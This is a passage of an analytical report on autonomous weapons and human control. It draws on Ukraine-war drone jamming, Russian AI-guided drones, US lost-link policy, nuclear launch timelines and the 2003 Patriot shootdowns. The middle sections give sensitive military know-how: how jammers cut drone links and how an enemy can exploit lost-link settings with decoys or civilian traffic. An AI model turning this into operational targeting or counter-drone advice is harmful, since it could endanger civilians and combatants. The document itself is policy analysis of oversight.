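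A wrong attack by one of these weapons usually does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, but the attacks are far more numerous. For illustration, a weapon that hits the wrong target once in 10,000 engagements would make 10 expected errors in 100,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000. Reducing the expected number to 0.1 would require an error rate of one in a million, the same limit the United States sets for a nuclear detonation in an accident. A total of 100,000 engagements is plausible, since CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, though most still depend on a human operator.

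At that scale, nobody can expect "never" to hold literally, so the question is how many errors are acceptable. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a CNA report, Lewis (2018) describes two standards. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would require perfection, since people expect soldiers not to target civilians. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would allow a weapon that puts civilians at less risk than a human soldier would. Lewis rejects Sparrow's standard because soldiers do not meet it either.

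The comparison with soldiers is more practical, but it doesn't account for how much errors differ in severity. Scharre warns that a mistaken attack during a crisis could cause unintended escalation. If a weapon sank a nuclear power's warship by mistake, the consequences might be closer to those of a nuclear accident than to those of an ordinary battlefield error.

### Cyber operations as an intermediate case

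Feaver and Geers compare nuclear predelegation with cyber operations. They conclude that cyber attacks do not pose the always/never dilemma because such attacks do not, at least for now, threaten a country's existence. But they still describe something partway between a general with advance authority and a weapon that selects its own targets.

Feaver and Geers find much the same pressure to hand over authority in cyber conflict. Malicious code can cross networks faster than any missile flies, the best attacks exploit weaknesses that only the attacker knows about, and few political leaders understand the technology. The damage is often complete before even a local commander can gather evidence and prepare a response. Feaver and Geers therefore suggest that the cyber equivalent of predelegation might be permission for an automatic response. Unlike Eisenhower's instructions, which passed a decision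 from the president to a general, automatic cyber defense passes it to software.

They think delegation is easy to accept for defense, because a program can block malicious traffic without identifying the sender. Retaliation is harder to delegate, because attackers hide behind other people's computers and an investigation may never identify them. The computer that a counterattack shuts down might also be doing legitimate work, such as supporting public health services. A program that retaliated automatically would therefore have the same problem as an autonomous weapon, since a valid authorization would not ensure that it had found the right target.

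Unpredictable attacks make this problem worse. Feaver and Geers expect cyber instructions to need more flexibility than nuclear ones did, since nobody can list the attacks in advance. Looser instructions leave more to the judgment of the person or machine carrying them out, as they did with Eisenhower's generals.

Cyber operations are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake by an autonomous weapon could do. Feaver and Geers point out that the effects of a cyber attack are often temporary and that victims can sometimes reverse them quickly. Operators can usually restore harmless traffic that their network wrongly blocked, but nobody can undo a drone strike on the wrong car. Autonomous weapons could therefore combine the high frequency of cyber operations with the irreversible harm of nuclear ones, though each attack would do much less harm than a nuclear one.

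### The argument that autonomy favors "always"

The case that delegating decisions to a weapon tilts the balance can be set out in four premises:

1. Jamming makes it costly for a weapon to wait for its operator.
2. Shortage of time also makes waiting costly.
3. Letting the weapon decide removes a check on wrong attacks.
4. Nothing else fully replaces that check.

Therefore, letting the weapon decide strengthens "always" at the expense of "never".

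A weapon that need not wait for human approval serves "always" better because it can still attack when its link is dead or its target is about to escape (premises 1 and 2). It weakens "never" only if human approval prevents some wrong attacks (premise 3) and limits set in advance cannot do the operator's job (the issue in premise 4).

### How a human limits the damage

Scharre bases his case for premise 3 on the damage a failing weapon can do before somebody corrects it or it stops, which he separates from the probability that it fails. That damage depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between the failure and the correction. A semi-autonomous weapon stops for approval after each task, so its operator can halt it once something looks wrong. The operator of a supervised weapon can also step in, but only after noticing the problem, understanding it and getting a command through.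 An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every 20 seconds and carries 30 missiles. An operator who must approve each shot might wrongly approve one, see the result and refuse the next. A supervisor who needs 50 seconds to react would stop the weapon after three wrong attacks. If nobody could intervene, it would fire all 30 missiles at wrong targets. If 40 of these weapons ran the same software and met the same conditions, they could make 1,200 wrong attacks.

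Scharre is especially worried about shared failures of this kind, which could cause many weapons to attack friendly forces at once. The cause could be hacking, a software error, or an enemy who has learned to manipulate the weapons' behavior. Human soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

The average error rate can hide this danger. Ten expected errors in 100,000 engagements might mean about ten separate mistakes, or a 1 in 1,000 chance that some unusual condition triggers a shared fault and causes 10,000 wrong attacks. A commander could tolerate ten separate mistakes, but might lose a war or start one if the shared fault occurred.

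Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, so he had no record of their failures and reasoned from how complex systems fail in general. His argument depends only on an operator sometimes being able to recognize a failure and stop it before it spreads. He does not claim that the operator prevents every error.

### Whether machines would do better

A common reply is that machines do not panic, tire or disobey. Lewis supports part of this, noting that AI can operate around the clock and that a narrow system, one built for a specific task, cannot deliberately decide to commit a war crime as a soldier can. A weapon with no life of its own to protect could also wait longer before firing on a possible threat.

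Each of these advantages has a drawback. A machine that never tires will keep repeating a programming error. An obedient machine will not commit a massacre on its own initiative, but it also will not refuse an unlawful order, and such refusals are one way people protect "never". A weapon that feels no fear may still have a low threshold for firing if the people who set it were afraid.

The poor record of human judgment gives this reply some support. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province whose position had been attacked every day for a week saw figures on a nearby ridge with what looked like a weapon. Their commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one of them. During major combat in the 2003 Iraq war, friendly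 fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties. CNA concludes that having a human decide whether to engage does not guarantee a good outcome.

Some of CNA's cases also support Scharre, although CNA uses them to show that people make mistakes. In February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province in the false belief that the people inside were about to attack. After the first missiles hit, the pilots saw people running away in brightly colored clothes, which suggested that they were women. The pilots stopped firing and reported possible civilian casualties. Human judgment had failed, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties, but the pilots limited the harm by responding to an unexpected sign that a weapon able to recognize only vehicles would have missed.

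People do not always notice mistakes so quickly, so a human check can limit damage and still be far too slow. At Nasiriyah in March 2003, American aircraft attacked a company of Marines at least eight times, and about 20 minutes passed before anyone detected the possible mistake. At least ten Marines died.

The claim that machines make fewer mistakes than people also does not address part of premise 3. It compares a machine with a person, while the premise compares a machine that a person checks with one that nobody checks. As an illustration, suppose software selects a wrong target 1 time in 1,000, and an operator working alone would do so 1 time in 100. Although the software is ten times better, wrong attacks still fall to 1 in 2,000 if the operator reviews its choices and catches half its mistakes. If he trusts it too much and catches only a tenth, they fall only slightly, to 9 in 10,000.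 He will also reject some valid targets, which makes the "always" requirement harder to meet.

The reply is stronger where people choose the targets themselves. In Kunar, the soldiers both made the error and served as the check on it. Replacing them with more accurate software might have reduced wrong attacks overall, even with nobody to stop it when it failed.

The Patriot system shows how weak human review can become. On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit in Iraq classified an American F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to CNA, the operator switched the firing units to an operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, which would make the weapon closer to operator-supervised. Lewis says instead that the system recommended the target and the operator approved it despite having information that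 it was not a missile, which would make the weapon closer to semi-autonomous. In both accounts, a person had the chance to prevent the attack and did not.

### Control before the trigger

CNA concludes from such cases that the decision to fire is only the last of many points at which people can prevent a mistake. Before the Patriot fired, planners had chosen where to put the battery and decided not to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A radar plane had already identified the fighter as friendly, but the Patriot crew did not connect that report with their own track. Better decisions at any of these points might have saved the pilot.

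The evidence from Afghanistan is more substantial. From 2009, the international force there began placing snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery and bombs, and studying normal civilian activity so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. The civilian casualties it caused fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. CNA attributes much of the improvement to making decisions earlier, away from the pressure of combat. One study of Afghanistan also found that drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' precise weapons. CNA blames the surrounding targeting process.

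Lewis uses this wider process to argue that the commonly feared risks of military AI, measured in civilian casualties and friendly fire, are low. He says some of the fears assume a general AI with its own intentions, which he considered a distant prospect in 2018, and others ignore the planning, rules and supervision that surround any use of force. The first argument is weaker now because it depended on a forecast about a fast-moving technology, while the second has held up better.

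But Lewis examines the fears that AI would destroy the world, that autonomous weapons would be unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them and that they could not tell soldiers from civilians. He does not examine the shared failure that Scharre describes. The risks he considers real include the lack of a human operator to override problems. He adds that military units often correct misunderstandings by continuing to talk to each other, which a weapon operating out of contact may be unable to do. He and Scharre largely agree on this point.

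The improvement in Afghanistan does not refute premise 3 either, because people still made the final decisions. It shows that earlier control improves those decisions, but not what would happen if people no longer made them. Premise 3 therefore holds as a claim about how far a failure can spread. It is much less certain that delegating decisions would increase the average number of wrong attacks, since good software might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

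CNA recommends that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong targets. That would help settle which weapons make fewer of these errors on average, but it could easily miss the failure that worries Scharre. If a shared fault had the 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in every 100,000 engagements, a military that recorded a million engagements would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

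## Jamming and the loss of the operator's link

Premise 1 of the argument is that jamming puts a weapon at a disadvantage if it waits for its operator. This problem occurs every day in Ukraine. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and most of them need a continuous link to a human operator to fly, find targets and attack. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most drones crash or drift off course.

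### How jamming cuts the link

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on three radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, one carries video back to the pilot, and one comes from navigation satellites and lets the drone calculate its position. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Depending on which signal is lost, the pilot can't control the drone, the pilot can't see where it is going, or the autopilot can't determine its position. Satellite signals are especially easy to drown out because they are very faint after traveling some 20,000 kilometers. An enemy can also lead the drone to the wrong place by sending false navigation signals, which is known as spoofing.

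Commands are most vulnerable to jamming near the target, because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. In a hypothetical example, a pilot is 8 kilometers from a tank that carries a jammer. When the drone is 250 meters from the tank, it is 31 times farther from the pilot than from the jammer. If both transmitters had the same power, the noise would reach the drone about 960 times as strong as the commands. Real antennas complicate this calculation, but distance favors the defender at the end of every flight.

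The drone also has to descend to hit a target on the ground, which puts hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the Earth between it and the pilot. On flat ground, the maximum radio range in kilometers is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A pilot with a 4-meter antenna could in principle reach a drone at 100 meters from almost 50 kilometers away, but if the drone descends to 1 meter, the range falls to about 12 kilometers.

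Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers and describes two Russian jamming methods. Large, generator-powered jammers disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable ones protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 meters. A drone flying at 20 meters per second would take about 12 seconds to cross 250 meters of jamming, at the time when its pilot most needs to steer it.

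### What a weapon can do without its operator

The designer or the commander has to decide beforehand what the weapon does when the link fails. In a nuclear bunker, losing contact might mean that the country's leaders are dead. A drone usually loses its link only because of a jammer or a hill in the way, so a fail-safe default will abandon many attacks that the commander still wants.

| Setting on lost link | "Always" | "Never" |
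|---|---|---|
| Return | Loses the attack but may save the weapon | Strong |
| Wait | Saves the attack if the link comes back in time | Strong while the weapon waits |
| Destroy itself | Loses the attack and the weapon | Strong, if nobody is underneath |
| Continue to a target already chosen | Saves the attack | Depends on the operator's choice still being right |
| Choose a new target | Saves attacks that had no target yet | Depends on the software |

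The cautious settings have problems of their own. A drone set to return may not find its way back if it has also lost satellite navigation, and if it does get back, it may lead the enemy to its crew. Waiting uses up the battery, so the weapon needs a second default for when power runs low, and an enemy can keep jamming until then. Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands, but over a village it could cause the kind of harm the setting was meant to prevent.

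### A thousand weapons

This example uses invented numbers to compare the settings. Suppose a force launches 1,000 weapons and 600 lose their link, 400 of them after an operator has chosen a target and 200 before. For simplicity, assume that every attack hits what the weapon aims at, that operators always choose correctly, and that weapons choosing for themselves are right 95% of the time.

| Setting for the 600 (illustrative) | Right attacks, out of 1,000 weapons | Wrong attacks |
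|---|---|---|
| Abort | 400 | 0 |
| Continue only to chosen targets | 800 | 0 |
| Also let the other 200 choose | 990 | 10 |

If the weapons that lose their link abort, all 600 of their attacks are lost. If those with targets already chosen continue, 400 of the attacks go ahead, which doubles the total and adds no wrong attacks. Letting the other 200 weapons choose their own targets adds 190 right attacks, which raises the total by just under a quarter, but it also produces all 10 of the wrong attacks.

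The estimate of zero wrong attacks on chosen targets is optimistic, because a target can change after the operator picks it. In the last 12 seconds, a bus might pull up beside the tank, or the tank's crew might climb out and surrender. If such a change happened once in 100 attacks, continuing would cause 4 wrong attacks that an operator with a working link might have called off.

The 95% depends on the surroundings as well as on the software. Suppose the software attacks 95% of the military trucks it meets and 5% of the civilian ones. Where the two kinds are equally common, 95% of its attacks are right. If the enemy moves his trucks to a highway with ten civilian trucks for every military one, the share of right attacks falls to

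0.95 / (0.95 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 66%.

The 200 weapons would then make about 131 right attacks and 69 wrong ones, although nobody had changed the software.

Decoys mainly weaken "always", while civilian traffic weakens both demands. If the enemy stays on the original road and puts out two perfect dummies for every real truck, the 200 weapons would hit about 66 real trucks, 131 dummies and 3 civilian trucks. Operators can also fall for decoys. CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition software can counter some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but that developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy adapts.

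### How an enemy can choose the default

The enemy largely determines the split between the 400 and the 200, because he decides where and when to jam. If he jams farther out, more weapons lose their link before an operator has chosen a target. Suppose this happens to 500 of the 600. Letting weapons continue to targets already chosen then recovers only 100 attacks. Letting the other 500 choose their own targets would add 475 right attacks and 25 wrong ones on the quiet road, or about 328 right and 172 wrong on the highway.

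An enemy who knows how a weapon is set to respond when it loses its link can exploit that setting. If the weapon aborts, a jammer is a cheap and almost complete defense. If it continues only to targets already chosen, he should jam early, before the operator has chosen one. If it can choose new targets, he can put out decoys or wait for a civilian convoy, then jam the link so that the software has to choose targets where its judgment is worst. He doesn't need to hack anything, and he can learn the settings by examining captured drones.

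A counterargument is that letting weapons choose targets when they lose the operator's link could discourage jamming. The enemy would gain less from jamming if it no longer stopped an attack, and he might endanger his own civilians by forcing weapons to select targets near them. If he jammed less as a result, more weapons would stay linked to their operators. This could work against an enemy who cares about those civilians, but not against one who is hiding among another population or who would welcome images of civilian casualties.

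It also assumes that the enemy is the one who cuts the link. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming often interferes with Ukrainian drones. Hills can also block the signal. A weapon set to choose new targets when it loses the link could therefore do so when nobody intended it to, quite possibly close to the troops who launched it.

### Holding a target that a person chose

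Ukrainian and Russian engineers have made most progress with the setting that continues to a chosen target. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through its final approach after an operator has picked the target. CSIS describes how one widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, works:

1. Before the mission, somebody enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone can't use that function without the code, so it does a small part of the job of a permissive action link.
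2. In flight, the pilot's screen shows how strong the signal is compared with the noise. If jamming gets bad, the pilot switches on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks the drone onto it.
4. The drone flies itself into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance toward thinner armor.

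Cruise control only gets the drone to a place where the pilot can see again. Target lock lets it attack without a link, but a person has still chosen the target.

A drone has to lock onto its target while it is still outside the jamming bubble. According to CSIS, target recognition software once worked at about 300 meters, barely beyond the edge of a typical bubble, and now averages 1 kilometer in combat. The longer range serves "always" well, but it also lengthens the flight after the lock. At 20 meters per second, a drone that locks on at 1 kilometer flies for 50 seconds before it hits, and if the link fails right after the lock, nobody can call off the attack during that time.

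Bondar's interviewees said that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These estimates come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, and some of the interviewees make the equipment. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without help, so their success rate would perhaps double, while a novice's might rise fivefold. A strike counts as a success if it lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

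Even if the true gain were half as large, waiting for a working link would still make many attacks fail, and premise 1 would hold. But these rates measure only the "always" side of the dilemma, because they don't count attacks on the wrong target. They also come mostly from letting software fly the last stretch toward a target that a pilot has confirmed, so they are good evidence for delegating the steering but provide little evidence about whether to delegate the choice of target.

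Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. It also says the risk of an unintended engagement is highest then, because no human can step in. Both points are right, but terminal guidance weakens the first. If a force already has terminal guidance, letting weapons choose their own targets adds only the attacks in which the link fails before anyone has picked a target.

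Terminal guidance was rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Terminal guidance has since spread to larger aircraft. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that in June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, said both sides had it on fixed-wing attack drones. Tan notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American missile that circles while its operator looks for a target, could also pursue a selected target after losing the data link. He also describes Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, in which operators picked the final target groups on their screens and the drones could continue without a signal.

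### Keeping the operator connected

Drones can avoid radio jamming by using a cable instead. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin optical fiber behind them. The fiber carries commands and video that a jammer can't disrupt, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, even behind a hill that would block a radio signal. Premise 1 is largely false for these drones, because the operator can approve the attack and call it off at the last moment without making it vulnerable to jamming.

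But the fiber's length limits the drone's range, and a longer spool weighs more, leaving less capacity for explosives. The fiber can snag on trees and wires or snap in a sharp turn, and many drones flying over the same ground can tangle their lines. Aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometers can't use it. Because a fiber can break, even a cabled drone needs a lost-link setting, although the drone will use it less often and an enemy can't trigger it from a distance with a radio jammer.

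Better radios help too. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its older X2 drone did badly in Ukraine because it used fixed frequencies. Shield AI, another American company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine in 2024 with seven powerful jammers running at once, and the aircraft reportedly passed. The V-BAT, whose software could estimate its position without GPS, then flew 95 kilometers into contested territory and found a battery of air defense missiles. It supplied the coordinates for a successful rocket strike but didn't carry out the attack itself. Both accounts come largely from the companies, and a stronger or closer jammer might still defeat the better radios.

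### The V2U and the drones with no link at all

The best-known claim that a weapon in this war picks its own targets is about Russia's V2U drone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russia was then using the V2U on the Sumy front, in northeastern Ukraine.

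The hardware is the best-established part of the claim. Captured V2Us contain a camera and a small computer built around a Jetson Orin, a module from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition on board. The drone probably navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. But the presence of a computer that can recognize targets doesn't prove that the drone selects them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that the drone could select targets if its makers had trained the software well, but cautions that the assessment is probably very nuanced.

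Early V2Us also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which would have let a pilot fly them over the mobile phone network. In September 2025, according to Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026), Beskrestnov reported that he had examined three without a modem. He concluded that the drone navigated and attacked by itself, and wrote that it had already attacked crowds at a market. A missing modem rules out a live pilot, but the drone could still be flying to coordinates that somebody entered before launch.

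Stronger evidence came from a 2026 attack, though the type of drone is less clear. On 6 July a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarizes a New York Times investigation of the attack. In it, Ukrainian officers and experts who had studied the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to the gas station, where it selected its exact target itself. The software had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a neighboring building and blew up before reaching the tanks.

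Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that the experts were persuaded by an unencrypted computer module containing pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognize and attack. The absence of control antennas would prove little by itself, since the drone could have followed a programmed route. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian system, if the findings are confirmed.

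People had chosen the gas station as the target, so the software had at most a narrow choice. Better software wouldn't necessarily have saved anyone, because a drone that flew perfectly would have hit propane tanks at a gas station in a city. The decision to send it there was the first failure of "never", and no lost-link setting could have corrected it.

Russia also seems to have built a version of its mass-produced Molniya drone with no radio link. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* relays a Ukrainian adviser's account of one that Ukrainian forces recovered. It had a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna or video transmitter. After launch it reportedly flies between programmed points and then searches for a target. Because it transmits nothing, detectors that pick up control signals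 also miss it.

Such a drone has no operator from the moment of launch and always chooses its own target, so an enemy can't use jamming to determine which setting it uses. The enemy can still shoot it down, and Телеграф describes interceptor drones as a cheap defense and the only effective one. But the design removes human supervision from every flight, including those on which nobody would have jammed the link.

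It is harder to say how common these weapons are, and Beskrestnov's statements differ in emphasis. In June 2026 he said that AI models able to select a target and decide to attack were still in early combat testing on both sides. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026) reports that by September he was saying that Russia had overtaken Ukraine and already had autonomous V2U and Molniya drones, and that Russian software could recognize a soldier by his weapon. The Russian experts in that article, published by the state outlet RT, answered that Russia had used such technology for a long time. This agreement between the two sides is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Ukraine has a reason to sound the alarm and Russia has a reason to boast.

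*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN, states as fact that Russian weapons can lock onto targets and continue after losing contact with their operator. It attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that they also search for and select targets. The available evidence roughly supports this difference in certainty. Russia has very probably used drones that select targets within an area or from a category that people set beforehand. How often the V2U does so, and how often it gets the target wrong, is unknown outside Russia.

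### The American rule on lost communications

The United States had a rule for this situation before the war in Ukraine. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, covers semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed platforms such as drones. Designers must ensure that if communications fail or deteriorate, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" beyond those an authorized operator has already chosen. Under this rule, the 400 weapons in the thousand-weapon example that already have chosen targets may continue, but the other 200 may not select targets themselves.

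The rule limits one category of weapon rather than banning all autonomous weapons. A developer who wanted a drone to choose new targets after losing its link could seek approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need was urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive most of the review's requirements, but not the legal review.

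The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the 2023 version did not radically change the policy. The lost-link sentence plausibly survived, but this is unconfirmed, so the 2012 wording is not safe to quote as current policy. Even if the sentence was dropped, the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which Tan quotes, has a similar effect, because a drone that began to pick its own targets when its link failed would no longer meet that definition.

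Much then depends on what counts as a specific target group. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the link is down, an operator can't look at the scene and choose again, so the drones must either give up or search the area for tanks that may not have belonged to the original formation. The directive doesn't make clear whether such a search would still count as attacking the group that the operator selected.

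## Too little time for a human decision

Premise 2 of the argument is that when time is short, waiting for a person is a disadvantage, even if the link to that person works perfectly. A person's approval is a real check only if he can learn something that might change his answer, and act on it, before the deadline. If checking a target takes 40 seconds and he has 20, he can only accept or reject the machine's assessment without verifying it, so his decision is close to a formality.

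### Minutes to order a launch

Launch under attack means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before its warheads arrive. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) describes what has to happen in that time. James Winnefeld is a retired admiral who headed NORAD, the command that warns of attacks on North America, and was later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

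Before the president can send a launch order, officers must work out what they have detected and reach him. They must then brief him on the attacker's apparent aims, his own options and the consequences of each, such as civilian deaths and fallout over neighboring countries. He has to judge whether the warning is real, and he may want to talk to advisers, who may be hard to find.

By the earlier figures, a missile from Russia takes 30 minutes to arrive, radar picks it up after ten, and crews need two minutes to launch. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers take three minutes to assess the attack and reach the president, three to brief him and two to send his order, and that the launched missiles need two more to get clear of their silos. That leaves him eight minutes to think. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and arrives in 15 minutes, the same steps would take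 22 minutes even if he spent no time thinking. He could save time only by skipping the radar confirmation or most of the briefing, the steps most likely to reveal a mistake.

Winnefeld has watched many exercises and thinks it highly likely that the president would be uncertain in those minutes. He fears that the president would either ignore a real attack or fire on a false warning. He argues that both mistakes become more likely when everyone assumes the only choices are to launch at once or do nothing.

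### Deciding at once and striking later

Winnefeld's proposal, "decide under attack", adds another choice. The president orders a response immediately, but the forces carry it out a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that took off on the warning and any land-based missiles that survive. If no warheads arrive, the president cancels the order. If the attack is real and kills him, the response still goes ahead. He can still order an immediate launch if he is certain that the attack is real.

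Davis would have the president put off the decision, so somebody has to survive to make it. Winnefeld's version doesn't require that. For a few hours it is a fail-deadly system, because the forces will strike unless they hear otherwise, but Winnefeld stresses that, unlike with Russia's Dead Hand, the president has given the order himself.

The plan's weak point is that the cancellation has to get through. Winnefeld thinks the danger is minuscule because several things would have to happen together: a false warning, an order to strike, and then either the loss of the whole command network in peacetime or the sudden incapacitation of a president with no successor at hand. But some of these events may share a cause. Winnefeld says a cyber attack might produce a false warning, and the same attack could damage the network that carries the cancellation.

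A president might also give the order more readily if he thought he could cancel it. Suppose he would order an immediate launch after 2% of false warnings but a delayed one after 30%. If cancellation fails once in 100 times, a mistaken strike follows 0.3% of false warnings under the delayed plan, compared with 2% under the immediate one. With these invented numbers, the delayed plan is safer as long as cancellation fails less than about once in 15 times. That failure rate seems achievable with hours to keep trying, unless somebody is attacking the network.

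### When the missile is coming at a ship

Winnefeld can remove the deadline because a submarine's missiles are still there hours later. A ship or base under missile attack has no such option, since an interceptor that leaves an hour late is useless. The time its crew has for a decision is roughly

(detection distance − interception distance) / missile speed − time to establish a track − interceptor's flight time.

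Many anti-ship missiles fly a few meters above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from distant radar. For a radar 20 meters above the sea and a missile at 5 meters, the formula used earlier for a drone's radio link gives a detection distance of 27.6 kilometers. The table assumes ten seconds to establish a track and an interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second.

| Threat (illustrative figures) | Detected at | Intercepted at | Speed | Time to decide |
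|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 27.6 km | 5 km | 300 m/s | 60 seconds |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 27.6 km | 5 km | 900 m/s | 10 seconds |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 100 km | 15 km | 1,500 m/s | 32 seconds |
| Small drone | 3 km | 1 km | 30 m/s | 56 seconds |

The drone is slow, but it is so small that radar detects it late. The figures are also for a single target. If eight subsonic missiles arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, he can approve only six before time runs out.

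Better detection can give the crew more time. If an aircraft's radar detects the subsonic missile 200 kilometers from the ship and passes the track to the crew, they have more than ten minutes. A ship can also launch decoys at once, which does little harm if the alarm is false. An interceptor that the crew can destroy in flight, as Patriot crews can, comes closest to Winnefeld's idea because it lets them shoot first and cancel afterward, though they have only seconds to cancel.

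### What the operator's silence means

The Patriot air defense system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A tired or confused operator who does nothing therefore prevents an attack in the first mode and permits it in the second.

Warships have similar settings. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. It is a ship's last defense and fires when the missile is only a kilometer or two away. A subsonic missile covers 1.5 kilometers in five seconds, so nobody could usefully approve each burst. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects the ship's radar to its longer-range missiles. Its crew can approve every shot or set rules beforehand for a threat's speed, height and direction. In its most automatic setting,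 Aegis fires at anything that meets those rules unless somebody intervenes.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

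The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a chain of failures:

- Patriot's computer recognized anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, drawn from weapons all over the world instead of those Iraq had. The Tornado's descent fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery could have used a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes.
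- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters by radio through a neighboring unit and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not give the firing mode. It uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without full links to headquarters.

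Commanders then added a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). They apparently wanted a second look at each target. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

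The safeguard failed on 2 April. Interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to be prepared, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

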